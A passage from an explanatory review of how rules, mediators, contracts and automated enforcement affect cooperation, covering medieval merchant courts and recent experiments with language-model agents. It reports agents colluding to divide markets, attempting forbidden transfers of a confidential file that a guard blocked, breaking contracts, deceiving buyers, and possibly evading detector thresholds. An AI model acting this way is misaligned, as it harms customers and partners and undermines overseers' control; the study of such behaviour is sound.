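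Suppose that an enquiry and a complaint cost 0.5 each and that half of any payment is lost on the way. The cheat has to give up 1, which cancels its extra profit, and the victim receives 0.5, which just covers the complaint. Future deals are worth at least 1 if δ is at least 2/3. In a harsher example from Milgrom and colleagues, cheating earns seven times as much as honesty, and a complaint costs as much as three honest deals earn. The system still works if δ is at least 0.9.

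When the system works, nobody cheats, so traders pay for enquiries but never for complaints or damages. Traders pay the enquiry fee because only those who enquired can complain. Without this rule, each trader would gain by leaving others to check for cheats, and a cheat could go on trading. The fees also pay the judge in years without disputes. But like any reputation, the judge's record deters only traders that keep the same name.

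Milgrom and colleagues also consider a dishonest judge, who threatens to falsely report that a trader has an unpaid judgment unless the trader pays a bribe. They find an equilibrium in which a trader who has never paid a bribe refuses and skips the deal, because it expects that a judge who succeeds once will demand a bribe before every later deal and take all the profit. The judge then loses the fee and gains nothing, so it has no reason to make the threat.

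A trader tempted to pay could hand over a small bribe, cheat its partner and abandon the market. To rule this out, the model needs a further condition, which can be written as

α ≤ Q + (1 − Q)δ/(1 − δ).

With α = 2 and Q = 0.5, δ must be at least 3/4, compared with 2/3 when the judge is honest. Traders therefore have to value future business more if they cannot count on an honest judge.

Milgrom and colleagues expect a different kind of bribe to be harder to prevent. A trader with an unpaid judgment can pay the judge to hide it, then cheat the next partner and share the profit with the judge. The judge and the trader both gain, and the partner does not know that the record is false.

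Doubts about the history behind this model go beyond the Champagne fairs. The law professor Emily Kadens, in *The Medieval Law Merchant*, calls the story of a separate merchant law a myth. Ogilvie and Carus (2014) find that economic history does not support several other supposed examples of private institutions replacing public ones.

### How language models use a third party

Tewolde and colleagues compared four ways of supporting cooperation among language-model agents. They used the prisoner's dilemma and the three-player pool described above, plus two other games. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers are tempted to undercut each other down to the lowest price. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest with another, who decides whether to share the returns. The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning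 switched on. The researchers prompted each model to maximise its own points and matched the models in every combination.

With repetition, the same players met again and could see their last three rounds, and each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another. With reputation, players met a new partner every round and saw a record of that partner's recent games. A fuller version also showed how the partner's earlier partners had behaved. Mediation and contracts applied to a single game.

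The table shows average payoffs, scaled so that 0 is what players get if everyone defects and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates. The last column gives the original points in the prisoner's dilemma, where players get 1 if everyone defects and 2 if everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | All four games, equal mix of models | All four games, after selection for payoff | Prisoner's dilemma, equal mix |
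|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 | 1.10 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 | 1.77 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | not calculated | 1.41 |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.23 | not calculated | 1.36 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.83 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.84 |

Without a mechanism, all the models except GPT-4o defected almost every time. The differences between the mechanisms are more surprising, because Tewolde and colleagues prove that repetition, the fuller form of reputation, mediation and contracts can all sustain full cooperation among rational players. Repetition and reputation require a high enough chance of another round, which their settings provided. However, the proofs don't predict how often real agents will cooperate.

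Cooperation fell sharply when partners changed, which matters for open systems because agents there mostly meet strangers. When a partner had defected in the previous round, the models defected against it in 80% to 100% of cases. But they also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record, which gives an agent little reason to build a good record. In Friedman and Resnick's theory, by contrast, newcomers have to earn good treatment. Longer records did not help either, perhaps because the models handle long histories badly.

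Contracts did better than mediation overall, but almost all of the difference comes from the three-player game, where contracts scored 0.88 and mediation 0.47 on the same scale. Their scores were close in the other three games. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate, and in a three-player game one player who doesn't delegate is enough to undo the mediator's plan. GPT-4o sometimes identified delegating as its best choice but still chose at random, in order to "stay unpredictable".

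The selection column shows what happens if users gradually switch to the models that earn the most. Tewolde and colleagues began with equal shares of the six models and repeatedly increased the share of those with higher payoffs. Without a mechanism, this selection drove out the more cooperative models and lowered everyone's payoff. With repetition, mediation or contracts, it drove out the models that handled the mechanism badly, and cooperation became almost complete. Competition between self-interested users can therefore support cooperation if the rules already make cooperating profitable.

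The agents also designed the mediators and contracts. Each agent proposed one and voted for every proposal it approved of, and the proposal with the most votes took effect. A mediator's design stated what it would do for each possible number of delegators, and a contract attached a payment to each action. In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, 80% to 89% of the proposed mediators made it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate. The rate was lower in the other two games. One good proposal was often enough, because the other agents usually recognised it and voted for it.

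### The same mechanisms in a market

In CoopEval's games, a contract takes effect with one vote and one signature. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) tested what happens when agents have to arrange every deal themselves. They placed 18 agents running on DeepSeek-V3 in a market with three goods. Each agent could make one good, losing 1 point per unit, and earned 3 points for each unit of the other two it consumed. The agents therefore had to barter, and an agent that accepted an offer could take the goods and deliver nothing. Over 200 rounds, Ng and Shen added 16 agents that always cheated.

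The mediator in this market works much like escrow. If both sides delegate a trade to it, it carries out the exchange without a fee, and neither can cheat. Under the contract mechanism, two agents can sign an agreement that requires whoever breaks it to give the other 6 points.

Honest agents earned an average of 1,556 points with the mediator, 1,209 with no mechanism and 1,130 with contracts. They completed 2,717 trades with contracts, compared with 12,563 with no mechanism. Agents refused or did not answer many proposed contracts, and they broke 21% of the contracts that came due. Ng and Shen argue that each contract took several steps, any of which could fail, and did not benefit agents that would have been honest anyway.

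This result seems to contradict CoopEval, where contracts did best, but CoopEval's agents almost always defected without a mechanism, so a contract had a great deal to improve. Agents in the market met the same 7 to 9 neighbours repeatedly and remembered how each had behaved, so they already traded extensively without contracts. Ng and Shen also ran each condition only once, and the gap between contracts and no mechanism is small enough that chance might explain it. The mediator's lead is much larger, and it held up when Ng and Shen tried to disrupt the market with deceptive agents. Those agents lowered honest agents' earnings by at most 13%.

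They also tested a court that resembles the law merchant. A victim paid 1 point to complain and received 3 if the court found the other agent guilty. Complaining about a real case of cheating was therefore profitable, as Milgrom and colleagues require. But agents rarely used the court, apparently because of the fee and a fine for invalid complaints, and honest agents earned only 852 points. A designer who relies on victims to complain should therefore check that they do, even when complaining is profitable.

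### What the third party has to be able to do

In both experiments, the program that ran the game also acted as the third party. It followed the mediator's plan, observed every action and moved points between players without fail. The results show how well language models use a reliable third party, but a marketplace still has to provide one.

Suppose a marketplace completes 1,000 deals a week, earns 1 euro on each, and holds 80 euros for each of 1,000 open deals. The 80,000 euros in its account equal 80 weeks of income. An owner who planned to close the business next year would make more by taking the money than by staying honest, unless someone outside the marketplace could prevent it. The law merchant's interest in future fees protects traders only while those fees are worth more than what he could steal.

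The third party also has to establish what each side did, and in the filter purchase that requires a reliable inspector. Without one, escrow also puts an honest seller at risk, because the buyer can falsely claim to have received the wrong filters.

Finally, someone must be able to collect the payments. CoopEval's agents could sign a contract for almost any number of points without owning them. A real agent might promise 10,000 euros in damages on behalf of a company that has only 500. Its partner should treat t as 500 or insist on a deposit.

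A mediator that does all this reliably will also do it for agents whose cooperation harms others. Two sellers that want to keep prices high face the same dilemma as the laboratory and the filter seller, since each gains by undercutting the other. If both hand their pricing to a mediator that keeps prices high as long as both delegate, neither has to trust the other not to undercut it, and their customers pay more. Tewolde and colleagues therefore advise caution in using their mechanisms.

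## Do enforced rules change what language-model agents do?

Two sellers can keep prices high without a mediator, or even exchanging messages, if each finds it profitable to leave part of the market to the other. In a study from January 2026, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested whether rules could stop language-model agents from doing this. They compared a market without rules, one with a written ban, and one in which software enforced the rules with fines.

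### How two firms divide a market

Each firm makes products A and B, and every round it decides how much of each to produce, up to 100 units in total. The price of a product is 100 dollars minus half the number of units that the two firms make between them. Suppose firm 1 can make A for 40 dollars and B for 50, and firm 2's costs are the reverse. Some possible outcomes for one round are:

| What the firms do | Price of A | Price of B | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
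|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each makes 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other | 63 | 63 | 1,444 | 1,444 |
| Each makes 60 units of its cheaper product only | 70 | 70 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| As above, but firm 1 also makes 20 units of B | 70 | 60 | 2,000 | 1,200 |

The first row is the competitive outcome, in which neither firm can earn more by changing only its own production. Both firms earn more if they divide the market, but each then has an incentive to enter the other's half, so this is another prisoner's dilemma. When the firms divide the market, customers pay 70 dollars instead of 63 and get 60 units of each product instead of 73.

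Each agent's prompt contained an instruction to maximise its firm's long-run profit, a record of the last 30 rounds and the agent's own notes. The agents could not send each other messages. Both firms used the same model in three configurations (GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Flash) and different models in the other three. Each version of the rules had 90 runs, 15 for each configuration.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues measured how far each firm in a run concentrated on one product and how far one firm dominated each product. They compared both measures with the competitive outcome and gave the run a collusion tier from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe). In the example above, a competing firm puts 64% of its output into its cheaper product. A run counts as severe if a firm puts more than about 84% into one product.

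### A written ban and a public rule graph

The written ban forbade the firms to coordinate their output, divide the market or hold back production to raise prices. It said that their decisions might be monitored, but it named no penalty.

The enforced version used the same ladder from warning to suspension, with ways back to good standing. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues set it out in a governance graph, a public record of the statuses a firm can have and the permitted moves between them. Each round, the software applies the graph in four steps:

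1. A detector examines the quantities and market shares, which are public. It looks for firms that change output sharply in the same direction, outputs that stay unusually similar, a firm that dominates a product, and a firm that concentrates on one product.
2. If a measure crosses a fixed threshold, the detector opens a case and attaches the evidence.
3. A second program checks whether the graph permits a change of status. If so, it makes the change, applies any penalty and records both.
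4. Before the next decision, each firm receives a notice of its own status, its rival's status and how to recover.

The detector is an ordinary program that applies fixed formulas, so no language model has to judge whether the firms are colluding. Fines take 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of 200 dollars. A suspended firm produces nothing for several rounds. A firm earns a credit after two clean rounds and can use it to lower its fine by one level.

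In the example, a fine of 35% on a profit of 1,800 dollars costs the firm 630 dollars. Dividing the market adds 356 dollars a round, so one fine cancels the gain from a little under two rounds. Whether the fine meets the deterrence condition therefore depends on how often the detector acts.

| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
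| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average total profit of the two firms | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The written ban made little difference on average, and its effect varied between models. When both firms used Grok-4 Fast, the mean tier fell from 3.20 to 2.40, but when both used GPT-5 Mini, it rose from 2.93 to 3.60. Enforced rules lowered the mean tier in all six configurations.

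Knowing the rules was rarely enough to prevent warnings and penalties. In 81 of the 90 runs with enforcement, at least one firm received a warning or a penalty, and the first typically took effect around the fifth round. The software issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions in all. A marketplace that adopted such a system could expect to use it often.

The study cannot separate the effects of the notices and the penalties because they came together. A notice included the advice to "diversify across commodities", which is much more practical than anything in the ban. A fourth version with the notices but without fines would show how much of the improvement came from the advice. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also tried several settings for the fines and credits before choosing them, but they describe no similar search for the best wording of the ban.

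The detector and the collusion tier also rely on the same two measures, so a firm that learns to avoid fines will automatically get a better score. Suppose each firm made 30 units of A and 30 of B. Both prices would still be 70 dollars, and each firm would earn 1,500, more than under competition. Yet the run would be in tier 0, because neither firm would specialise or dominate a product. The detector might detect the identical outputs, but they would not affect the tier. Total profits did fall under enforcement, which suggests that customers benefited, but the fines account for part of that fall.

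A high tier doesn't prove that the firms had anything like an agreement, either. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) argue that firms collude only if they would punish a member that cheats. They test for punishment by copying a market while it is running, forcing one agent in the copy to cut its price, and comparing its rival's next moves with those in the original. Of nine language models that set prices without special training, only GPT-5.2 punished the cut. The others that reached high prices mostly did so by following rules of thumb that didn't depend on the market.

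A firm in the market for A and B could similarly concentrate on one product just because it is cheaper to make. Customers pay the same price whether or not the firms have a deal, but the difference matters to a designer because advice might be enough to correct a bad rule of thumb, while firms that enforce a deal on each other need a reason to give it up.

Ng and Shen provide a little evidence on how the graph works elsewhere. They adapted it for their barter market, where it fined and suspended agents that often took goods without delivering their own. Honest agents earned 1,288 points, only 79 more than without any mechanism and far fewer than with the mediator. They ran each setup only once, so the small gain could be due to chance.

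### A confidential file and two specialists

A written rule did much better in *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, August 2026), the first paper from POLIS, a research programme on rules for groups of AI agents. In the study, an agent of the organisation Alpha holds a confidential file and needs a specialist to work on it. It can use one of Alpha's own specialists or one from another organisation, Beta. Alpha's rule forbids sending the file to Beta unless someone has approved the transfer or the agent has removed the sensitive content in an authorised way.

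The outside specialist always earned the agent 10 points. The inside route earned 10, 8, 5 or 2, depending on the version of the task, and asking for approval before using the outside specialist earned 9. An agent could therefore lose as little as one point by obeying the rule.

Abdullah X ran 96 versions of the task with each of four models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Mistral Small 4, GPT-4.1 Mini and DeepSeek V3.2. That makes 384 episodes for each of six arrangements:

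| Arrangement | Episodes with a violation | Tasks completed without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 46 | 332 |
| Brief written rule | 27 | 349 |
| Detailed written rule | 0 | 365 |
| Detailed rule plus the file's original permission | 7 | 359 |
| Guard that relies on a changeable local record | 22 | 358 |
| Guard that relies on the original authority | 0 | 367 |

A guard here is a program that checks each action before it takes effect. Without a rule against using the outside specialist, no agent used it when both routes earned the same number of points, but about one in five did when the inside route earned only 2 points. This shows how a reward affects agents that have not been told of a rule.

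The weaker guard failed because it relied on a local record that could stop matching the permission Alpha originally gave. The failures also depended heavily on the model, with DeepSeek V3.2 accounting for 18 of the 22 violations and Mistral Small 4 for the other four.

There were no violations under either the detailed rule or the stronger guard. With the detailed rule, no agent attempted a forbidden transfer. With the stronger guard, agents attempted a forbidden transfer in 51 episodes, and the guard blocked every attempt. The agent could then try something else, and in 44 of those 51 episodes it finished the task by a permitted route.

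For Alpha, the result is the same as long as the agent keeps reading the rule correctly. In a separate test with three phrasings of the same tasks, violations reappeared in 1.7% of episodes under the detailed rule but in none under the stronger guard. Even with no violations in 384 episodes, the true rate could be almost 1%.

The experiment cannot show whether words or software work better in general, because the arrangements also gave the agents different information. Also, only Alpha's agent made a decision. The program marked the task as complete once that agent had chosen a specialist, so no agent from Beta ever acted.

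Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives*, tested more directly whether enforcement needs the agents' cooperation. In their simulated settlement, inhabitants fetch water and mine ore, and a central ledger accepts or refuses every action based on the actual state of the world. The researchers disabled parts of the inhabitants' reasoning, replaced all of it with a language model, and gave the original inhabitants false information from a source they trusted.

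Inhabitants who believed the false information made roughly 900 attempts per run, and the ledger rejected them all. The ledger never accepted the same work twice or recorded an unfinished task as done, whatever the researchers did to the inhabitants. But these results come from one simulated world, and no capable agent in it was searching for a way around the ledger.

### Why a written rule worked in one study and failed in the other

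One likely reason is that the detailed POLIS rule was clearer than the market ban. It named the forbidden transfer and listed what the agent could do instead, such as using the inside specialist or asking for approval. The market ban prohibited firms from specialising in one product while leaving another to a competitor, but it also instructed them to choose the quantities that maximised their own profit. A competing firm in the earlier example already makes more of its cheaper product, and the ban didn't specify how much more was too much.

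The POLIS results support this explanation, because the brief and detailed rules applied to the same tasks with the same rewards. Under the brief rule, 27 violations remained, compared with none under the detailed rule. But more text did not always help, as seven violations returned when Abdullah X added the file's original permission to the detailed rule.

Clear instructions can also correct a side effect of an enforced limit. In another POLIS experiment, four agents shared 100 units of computing capacity, and the software capped each request at 30. When agents with smaller needs could see the cap, some asked for exactly 30. Agents told to maximise their own payoff did this in 7 of 256 decisions when they could see the cap, and never when it was hidden. Among agents told to maximise everyone's welfare, the count rose from 2 with the cap hidden to 16 with it visible. After Abdullah X added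 an instruction to request only what the task needed, no agents did this.

Profit pressure may also explain part of the difference. Alpha's agent could follow the rule by giving up one point. A firm that expected to share a divided market would lose 356 of 1,800 dollars every round if both firms returned to competition, and it had been instructed to maximise long-run profit.

A file transfer is also a single act, so the agent can check it against the rule beforehand. A divided market develops over many rounds from the decisions of two agents. Making 60 units of A in any single round doesn't break the ban, so both firms may fail to notice when an ordinary production plan has become a violation.

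But written bans can work even when agents compete for profit over many rounds. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), language-model agents set prices against each other for up to 1,000 periods. When instructed not to collude, they set prices 28% to 30% below the study's benchmark in three of the four pairings and 2% below it in the other. Each pairing was run only five times.

Clarity is the explanation that best fits all three studies. An agent that sets one price can easily tell which direction is more competitive, but an agent that divides its production between two products cannot. None of the studies varied clarity, profit and repetition separately, so this explanation is plausible but untested. It is worth rewriting a vague rule before building a system of fines to enforce it.

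### Choosing a group with or without sanctions

In these experiments, the researchers imposed the rules, but in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) let language-model agents choose whether to be subject to sanctions. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. At the start of each round, every agent joined either a group whose members could reward and punish each other or a group without sanctions. Each agent then decided how many of its 20 tokens to put into its group's pool, which grew by 60% before the members shared it equally.

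If all seven agents join the same group and contribute everything, each gets 32 tokens back. An agent that keeps its 20 tokens while the others contribute ends up with about 47. In the group with sanctions, a member can spend one token to take three from another. If the other six each spend one token on the free-rider, the free-rider loses 18, more than the roughly 15 it gained. The members can therefore deter free-riding for one token each, but each member keeps that token if it leaves the punishment to the others.

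The table compares some of the models with people who played a similar game in an earlier experiment. The figure for people's choice of group comes from the final rounds.

| Players | Chose the group with sanctions | Average contribution out of 20 | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93% | 18.3 | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.6% | 18.7 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.5% | 14.3 | 0.05 |
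| GPT-4o | 97.5% | 13.7 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o mini | 58.9% | 14.9 | 0.50 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 100% | 11.1 | 0.71 |
| o1-preview | 47.6% | 9.2 | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 28.0% | 5.4 | 0.60 |

The last three are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They contributed less than the others, and o1-mini contributed a quarter of its tokens or less in 69% of its decisions. In a group without sanctions, its explanation was that nothing there enforced cooperation, so it would earn most by contributing nothing.

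Models that chose sanctions more often generally contributed more, although GPT-4o mini contributed more than GPT-4o while choosing sanctions much less often. The general pattern does not prove that sanctions made the models contribute, because the agents selected their own group. A model's cooperativeness might lead it both to join the group with sanctions and to contribute generously.

People mostly used the sanctions to punish, whereas every model preferred to reward. A reward only transfers one token from the giver to the receiver. Groups of language models may therefore leave free-riders unpunished when enforcement depends on volunteers. Software that applies penalties automatically, as in the market for A and B, avoids this problem.

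### Agents that write their own rules

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five language-model agents share a resource, such as a stock of fish, and can talk to each other. If they take too much, the resource collapses. Even the best model of the time prevented collapse in fewer than 54% of runs, and communication was important to success.

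In one version of the simulation, described in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), a prompt told the agents how much each could take without shrinking the next month's stock, if everyone took the same amount. Nothing enforced this limit, so the agents could still take more.

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let the agents add enforcement themselves. After each harvest, an agent could propose a law written as a short program. Software tested the proposal, the agents voted, and the software applied every approved law in all later rounds. The laws could limit catches, impose penalties, redistribute savings or expel a member.

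Rehm tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. When fish were plentiful, the five agents needed 35 fish a round and could take 50 from a full lake without reducing the next round's stock. Communities survived without any member starving in 52.5% of runs without laws and 75% of runs with them. Each figure comes from 40 runs, and chance could explain the difference after correction for the number of comparisons.

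Laws made almost no difference when the lake could not feed everyone, raising survival without starvation only from 0% to 2.5%. Agents often proposed expelling a member so that the rest could live on the catch, but a majority approved only 3.4% of those proposals. When the community began with 100 units in a treasury, survival reached 27.5%, mostly because the agents voted to share the reserve. Software can enforce a law reliably only after the agents have agreed to one, and limiting catches does not increase the supply of fish.

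### Obeying the rules and relying on a stranger

Most of these experiments measure whether agents follow rules, not whether they trust each other. Better compliance gives other agents a good reason to trust, because their partners are more likely to keep their agreements. But it does not show that those agents notice the improvement or make more deals because of it.

In the market for A and B, the rules protected customers, but a price formula represented them, so no customer could decide whether to trust the firms. In the POLIS study, Beta's specialist never had to decide whether to rely on Alpha. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues come closer to testing trust, because an agent that contributes tokens depends on the other members of its group, whose names change every round. But joining a group with sanctions is different from relying on its members. The medium-reasoning version of o3-mini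 joined the group with sanctions every time and still kept almost half its tokens.

In Ng and Shen's experiment, the mediator handled 57.8% of trades. The agents carried out the rest directly, and nobody cheated. Because the mediator was free and the agents could see their partners' past behaviour, the figure doesn't show how many deals with strangers they would have refused without the mediator.

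Economists measure trust more directly with the trust game, which CoopEval also included. In one version, the first player can send any part of 10 dollars to the second, the experimenter triples the amount sent, and the second player decides how much to return. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026) explains that the game is appealing because it treats trust as voluntarily taking a risk based on beliefs about the other player.

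The amount sent is still an imperfect measure of trust. *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models* (2025) points out that people sometimes send money out of generosity rather than trust, even when the receiver cannot return any. *Social Priors* (2026) therefore also asked language models to predict how much they would get back if they sent all 10 dollars. OLMo sent a stranger 3.40 dollars after training that encouraged a favourable view of others, compared with 1.10 dollars after training that encouraged an unfavourable view. Yet its predicted return was slightly lower after the favourable training, at 12.60 dollars compared with 13.20.

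A test of institutional trust could combine these measures. An agent would face the same kind of stranger with and without a refund scheme, and the experimenter would record what the agent sent and what it expected back. A version in which the receiver cannot return anything would show how much of the transfer was generosity.

*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) offers a rare measure of reliance under different rules. In its markets, as in car repair, an expert diagnoses a customer's problem, chooses a treatment and sets the bill, and the customer cannot tell whether the expensive treatment was necessary. GPT-5.1 agents played four experts and four customers. A solved problem was worth 10 points, and a customer who refused every expert kept 1.6 points.

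The study compared three sets of rules. One had no restrictions, another required experts to charge for the treatment they actually provided, and the third, liability, required them to solve the customer's problem. Under liability, a customer would get 10 points minus the price, whatever the expert's motives were. In a single round, markets mostly broke down unless liability applied or the experts were instructed to care about everyone's total gain.

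In theory, honest billing should have been enough to protect customers. If the cheap treatment costs an expert 2 points and the expensive one 6, prices of 3 and 7 give a profit of 1 on either, so the expert has no reason to choose the wrong one. A customer who understands this can expect 5 points on average, as many as under liability. But the customers mostly looked at the price and ignored what the expert stood to gain. Such agents may therefore find it easier to rely on safeguards that limit their losses directly than on those that work through a partner's incentives.

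When the same markets ran for 16 rounds, prices fell and most customers began to use the experts, but fraud continued. A marketplace operator who measured only participation would conclude that trust had improved, even though customers were still receiving the wrong treatments.

Deposits can make seller agents more honest. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o agents as buyers and sellers. Sellers overstated the quality of their products when ratings were the only check on them. In another version, a seller could back its description with a deposit, which the buyer would receive after successfully challenging the description. This reduced deception and raised welfare, even when sellers were under simulated financial pressure. Buyers could see which products had deposits, so the same design could also be used to measure how much deposits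 increase purchases.

All these studies used models older than those in use in December 2026, and the results do not show which way newer models would differ. Reasoning models were the worst free-riders in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' game, but in Rehm's version with too few fish, extended reasoning raised survival from 2.5% to 27.5%. A newer model might understand a vague ban better and comply with it, or it might find more profitable ways to stay just below a detector's thresholds.

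## Can rules and sanctions make things worse?

A penalty for failure can give some agents a reason to let a shared task fail. *Institutional Red-Teaming* (Chen, 2026) studies this with a game in which three language-model agents have to pay a certain amount into a common fund. Chen kept the agents, their goal and the task fixed and changed only the rule for who bears the loss if the fund falls short.

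Each agent starts with its own resources, and the game lasts up to three rounds. In each round the agents choose how much to contribute, and they succeed when the total reaches a threshold. If they fall short after the first or second round, one agent may have to drop out and forfeit its remaining resources. If they fall short after the third, all the remaining agents drop out. Each agent is prompted to survive and become the richest. Dropping out represents whatever loss a real system might impose, such as shutting an agent down or slowing it.

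### Five rules and the strategy each invites

| Rule | Who drops out after a failed round | The bad strategy it invites |
|---|---|---|
| All or nothing | Nobody until the last round, then everyone | Wait for the others to pay, since delay costs nothing yet |
| Random | One agent, by lot | Keep your resources and gamble, since paying does not lower your own risk in the draw |
| Vote | The agent with the most votes | Hold back your resources as leverage and vote someone else out |
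| Poorest loses | The agent with the least left | Pay little, so that someone else stays the poorest |
| Richest loses | The agent with the most left | Pay just enough to make someone else the richest |

Suppose the agents have 1, 5 and 6 units and the threshold is 10. Together they have 12, so they can succeed in the first round with 2 units to spare. But suppose nobody contributes anything in that round.

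If the poorest loses, the agent with 1 unit drops out. The other two still have 11 units between them and can pay the 10 in the next round. The agent with 1 unit cannot prevent this, because it is the poorest whether it pays or not. Neither of the others can rescue it alone. If the agent with 6 pays everything, the fund is still 4 short, and that agent has nothing left and drops out instead. An agent that expects the others to hold back therefore does best to hold back too.

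The two survivors gain no resources this way, and they would have saved a unit between them if the poorest agent had paid its share. But they have been told to finish as the richest, and after paying 10 they have only 1 unit left between them. If the poorest agent had kept its unit, it would have finished at least level with both.

The same empty round is far more dangerous under the other rules that remove an agent. If the richest agent is removed, the remaining two have 6 units and can no longer reach 10, so everyone is lost. A random draw has the same result two times out of three. Sacrificing the poorest agent is tempting because the group can still finish the task without it.

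### No rule was safest for every model

Chen divided 12 units among the agents in 19 ways and combined each division with every threshold from 1 to 12, which gives 228 contexts. Seven populations, each made up of a single model, played every context under all five rules, for 33,924 games in total. The table shows the average percentage of agents that dropped out.

| Model | All or nothing | Random | Vote | Poorest loses | Richest loses |
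|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 41 | 16 | 18 | 48 | 9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 23 | 40 | 76 | 71 | 37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0 | 15 | 32 | 34 | 30 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 0 | 13 | 13 | 16 | 29 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 0 | 9 | 8 | 15 | 22 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 18 | 35 | 19 | 42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 21 | 47 | 46 | 58 |

Changing only the rule shifted losses by amounts ranging from 22 percentage points for GPT-4.1 Nano to 58 for Claude Haiku 4.5. A designer who tested only Gemini 3 Pro would choose "richest loses", which was the worst rule for four of the other models. Gemini 3 Pro lost 41% of its agents under "all or nothing", which looks like a safe choice for most of the models.

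The rule against the poorest agent had the most consistently bad results. It was never clearly the safest rule for any model in any context, and a poorest agent dropped out in 30% to 87% of games. The task did not make these losses inevitable. Chen also simulated agents that cooperate wherever the rule allows a stable way to do so, apart from occasional random payments. Only 4% of these agents dropped out under this rule, compared with 71% for GPT-5.1.

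GPT-5.1 did even worse with voting, although voting sounds fairer. In failing games, its agents contributed only 5% of the threshold in the first round and then voted out both rich and poor members. Each departure removed resources from the group, and further losses followed in 87% of those games.

### What naming the loser changes

Chen then tested whether it matters that the rule names the agent who will lose, using only GPT-5.1 in 17 contexts. In single-round games, a poorest agent dropped out 81% of the time when Chen stated in the prompt that the poorest would bear the loss, and 22% of the time when Chen deleted that sentence but left the payoffs unchanged. Average payments rose from 29% to 129% of the threshold after the deletion.

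The deleted sentence also contained information, so Chen goes too far in concluding that the naming, rather than the arithmetic of payoffs, drives the targeting. An agent with 6 units that knows the poorest will lose also knows that it is safe. Without the sentence, it might be the one to drop out, so even a purely calculating agent would have more reason to pay. Another of Chen's tests fits this explanation. When the prompt kept the information but lost its dramatic wording, targeting in the three-round game hardly changed, at 84% compared with 87%.

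Secrecy protected the poorest agent only briefly. Over three rounds, targeting under the anonymous rule climbed back to 65%, because the agents saw who dropped out first and worked out the rule. Secrecy also did harm when the richest agent was at risk, because that agent no longer knew it needed to rescue the group. Losses rose by 29 percentage points. An institution also can't easily hide rules that it wants strangers to rely on, so it is better to replace a rule like this than to conceal it.

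### Three experiments with people

Economists had argued long before this that control can displace the goodwill it is meant to support. In Kosfeld and Falk's (2006) *The Hidden Costs of Control*, a worker chose how much work to do for another participant, who could first require a minimum amount. Most workers did less when the other participant imposed a minimum, and most of those who did less said they took it as a sign of distrust.

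Stricter control did not consistently raise or lower the first participant's earnings. As a made-up example of how this can happen, suppose six workers in ten would do 30 units of work unasked and the other four would do nothing, for an average of 18. If a minimum of 10 offends the willing workers so much that they do only 15, and the other four do the required 10, the average falls to 13. A minimum of 25 raises the average to at least 25, however offended the workers are.

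Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa over 20 weeks in 1998. Parents were supposed to collect their children by four o'clock, and a teacher had to stay behind if they didn't. In the fifth week, six randomly chosen centres began to charge 10 shekels per child for a delay of ten minutes or more. A babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour at the time. The centres dropped the fine at the start of week 17. Averaging their figures for each centre gives these numbers of late pickups per week:

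| | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Gneezy and Rustichini explain this by what the parents learned. The contract specified no consequence for lateness, so a parent who came late too often might have feared something serious, such as the centre excluding the child. Parents could infer from the fine that 10 shekels was the worst that could happen.

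Suppose a parent values an extra half hour at 15 shekels and thinks each late pickup carries a 1% risk of exclusion, which would cost the family 2,000 shekels. The expected cost of being late is then 20 shekels, so the parent comes on time. If a 10-shekel fine leads the parent to stop expecting exclusion, being late costs only 10 shekels and is worth it. When the fine ends, the parent still doesn't expect exclusion and so has no reason to become punctual again.

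Bohnet, Frey and Huck (2000), in *More Order with Less Law*, looked at contracts that a court enforces only some of the time. The first player decides whether to offer a contract, and the second decides whether to honour it. Each gets 50 cents without a contract and 150 if the second player honours it. If the second player breaks it and the court steps in, the first gets 150 and the second 120. If the court does not step in, the first gets 20 and the second 250. The average payoffs from a broken contract are therefore:

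| Chance of enforcement | Second player, who breaks the contract | First player |
|---|---|---|
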